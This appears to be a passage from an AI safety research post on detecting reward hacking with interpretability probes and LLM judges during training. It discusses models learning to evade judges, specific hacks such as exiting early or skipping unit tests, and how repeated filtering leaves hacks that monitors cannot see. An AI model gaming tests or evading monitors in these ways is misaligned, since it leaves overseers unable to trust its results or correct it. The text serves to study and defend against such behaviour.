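A developer could train against one probe and reserve another as a check. This would answer the commenter's objection to Nanda if the reserved probe still works after training against the first.

Researchers have tested parts of this arrangement. In Wong and colleagues' penalty runs, probes on most other layers drifted much less than the probe used for the penalty. But all the probes were trained on the same data, so they would probably misjudge many of the same responses. The risk of shared errors is clearer in the experiments with LLM judges. When a model learnt to evade one judge, three others not used in its training also lost much of their accuracy. A reserved probe should therefore differ from the training probe in its data, and preferably its concept, not just its layer. No experiment described so far has tested whether such a probe catches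 the hacks that the training probe misses.

The check also loses value each time a developer acts on it. Suppose 30% of training runs end in hacking, and the reserved probe rejects 80% of these runs and 10% of the honest ones. If the developer keeps only the runs that the probe accepts, about 9% of the remaining models hack. That is a large improvement, but the probe has already missed all of these hacking models, so running it on them again would reveal nothing. If the developer repeats the process over many generations of models, the surviving bad behaviour will increasingly be of the kind the probe can't detect.

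*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes keeping a version of the model from before any training on interpretability tools. Developers would run their safety evaluations on that version and trust the newer one no more than the old. The idea is untested, and the evaluations would miss any new reward hack the model learned after that version was saved.

### Using flags only to repair the environment

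The most cautious way to use a probe's flag during training is to keep it out of the reward and have a person read the flagged response, find the flaw in the scoring program and fix it. The fix removes the reward for every use of that exploit, including those the probe missed.

A probe far too inaccurate to use for a penalty can still be useful here, because a researcher needs just one confirmed hack to discover that responses can replace run_tests(). If 0.1% of rollouts contain hacks, a researcher using the deception probe at its middle threshold would read about 190 false alarms for each hack found. That is tedious but possible, and an LLM judge could sort the flags first.

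OpenAI has used flags in this way, though they came from a monitor of the model's written reasoning. Mowshowitz recounts that the company found two common tricks for getting past unit tests, exiting the program early and skipping the tests, and then intervened against both by hand. Yo Shavit of OpenAI called this kind of bug-fixing useful in practice during frontier training runs. The closest example using a model's internal activity is the study in which sparse autoencoder features helped researchers find duplicate diary entries. None of the probe studies measured what happens when researchers fix an environment in response to a probe's flags and then continue training.

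Baker and colleagues warn, in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, that fixing only the flaws a monitor finds could still push a model towards hacks that the monitor can't find. They had seen no evidence of this when they wrote. The effect should be weaker than that of a penalty, because a repaired environment doesn't reward honest responses differently based on their probe scores.
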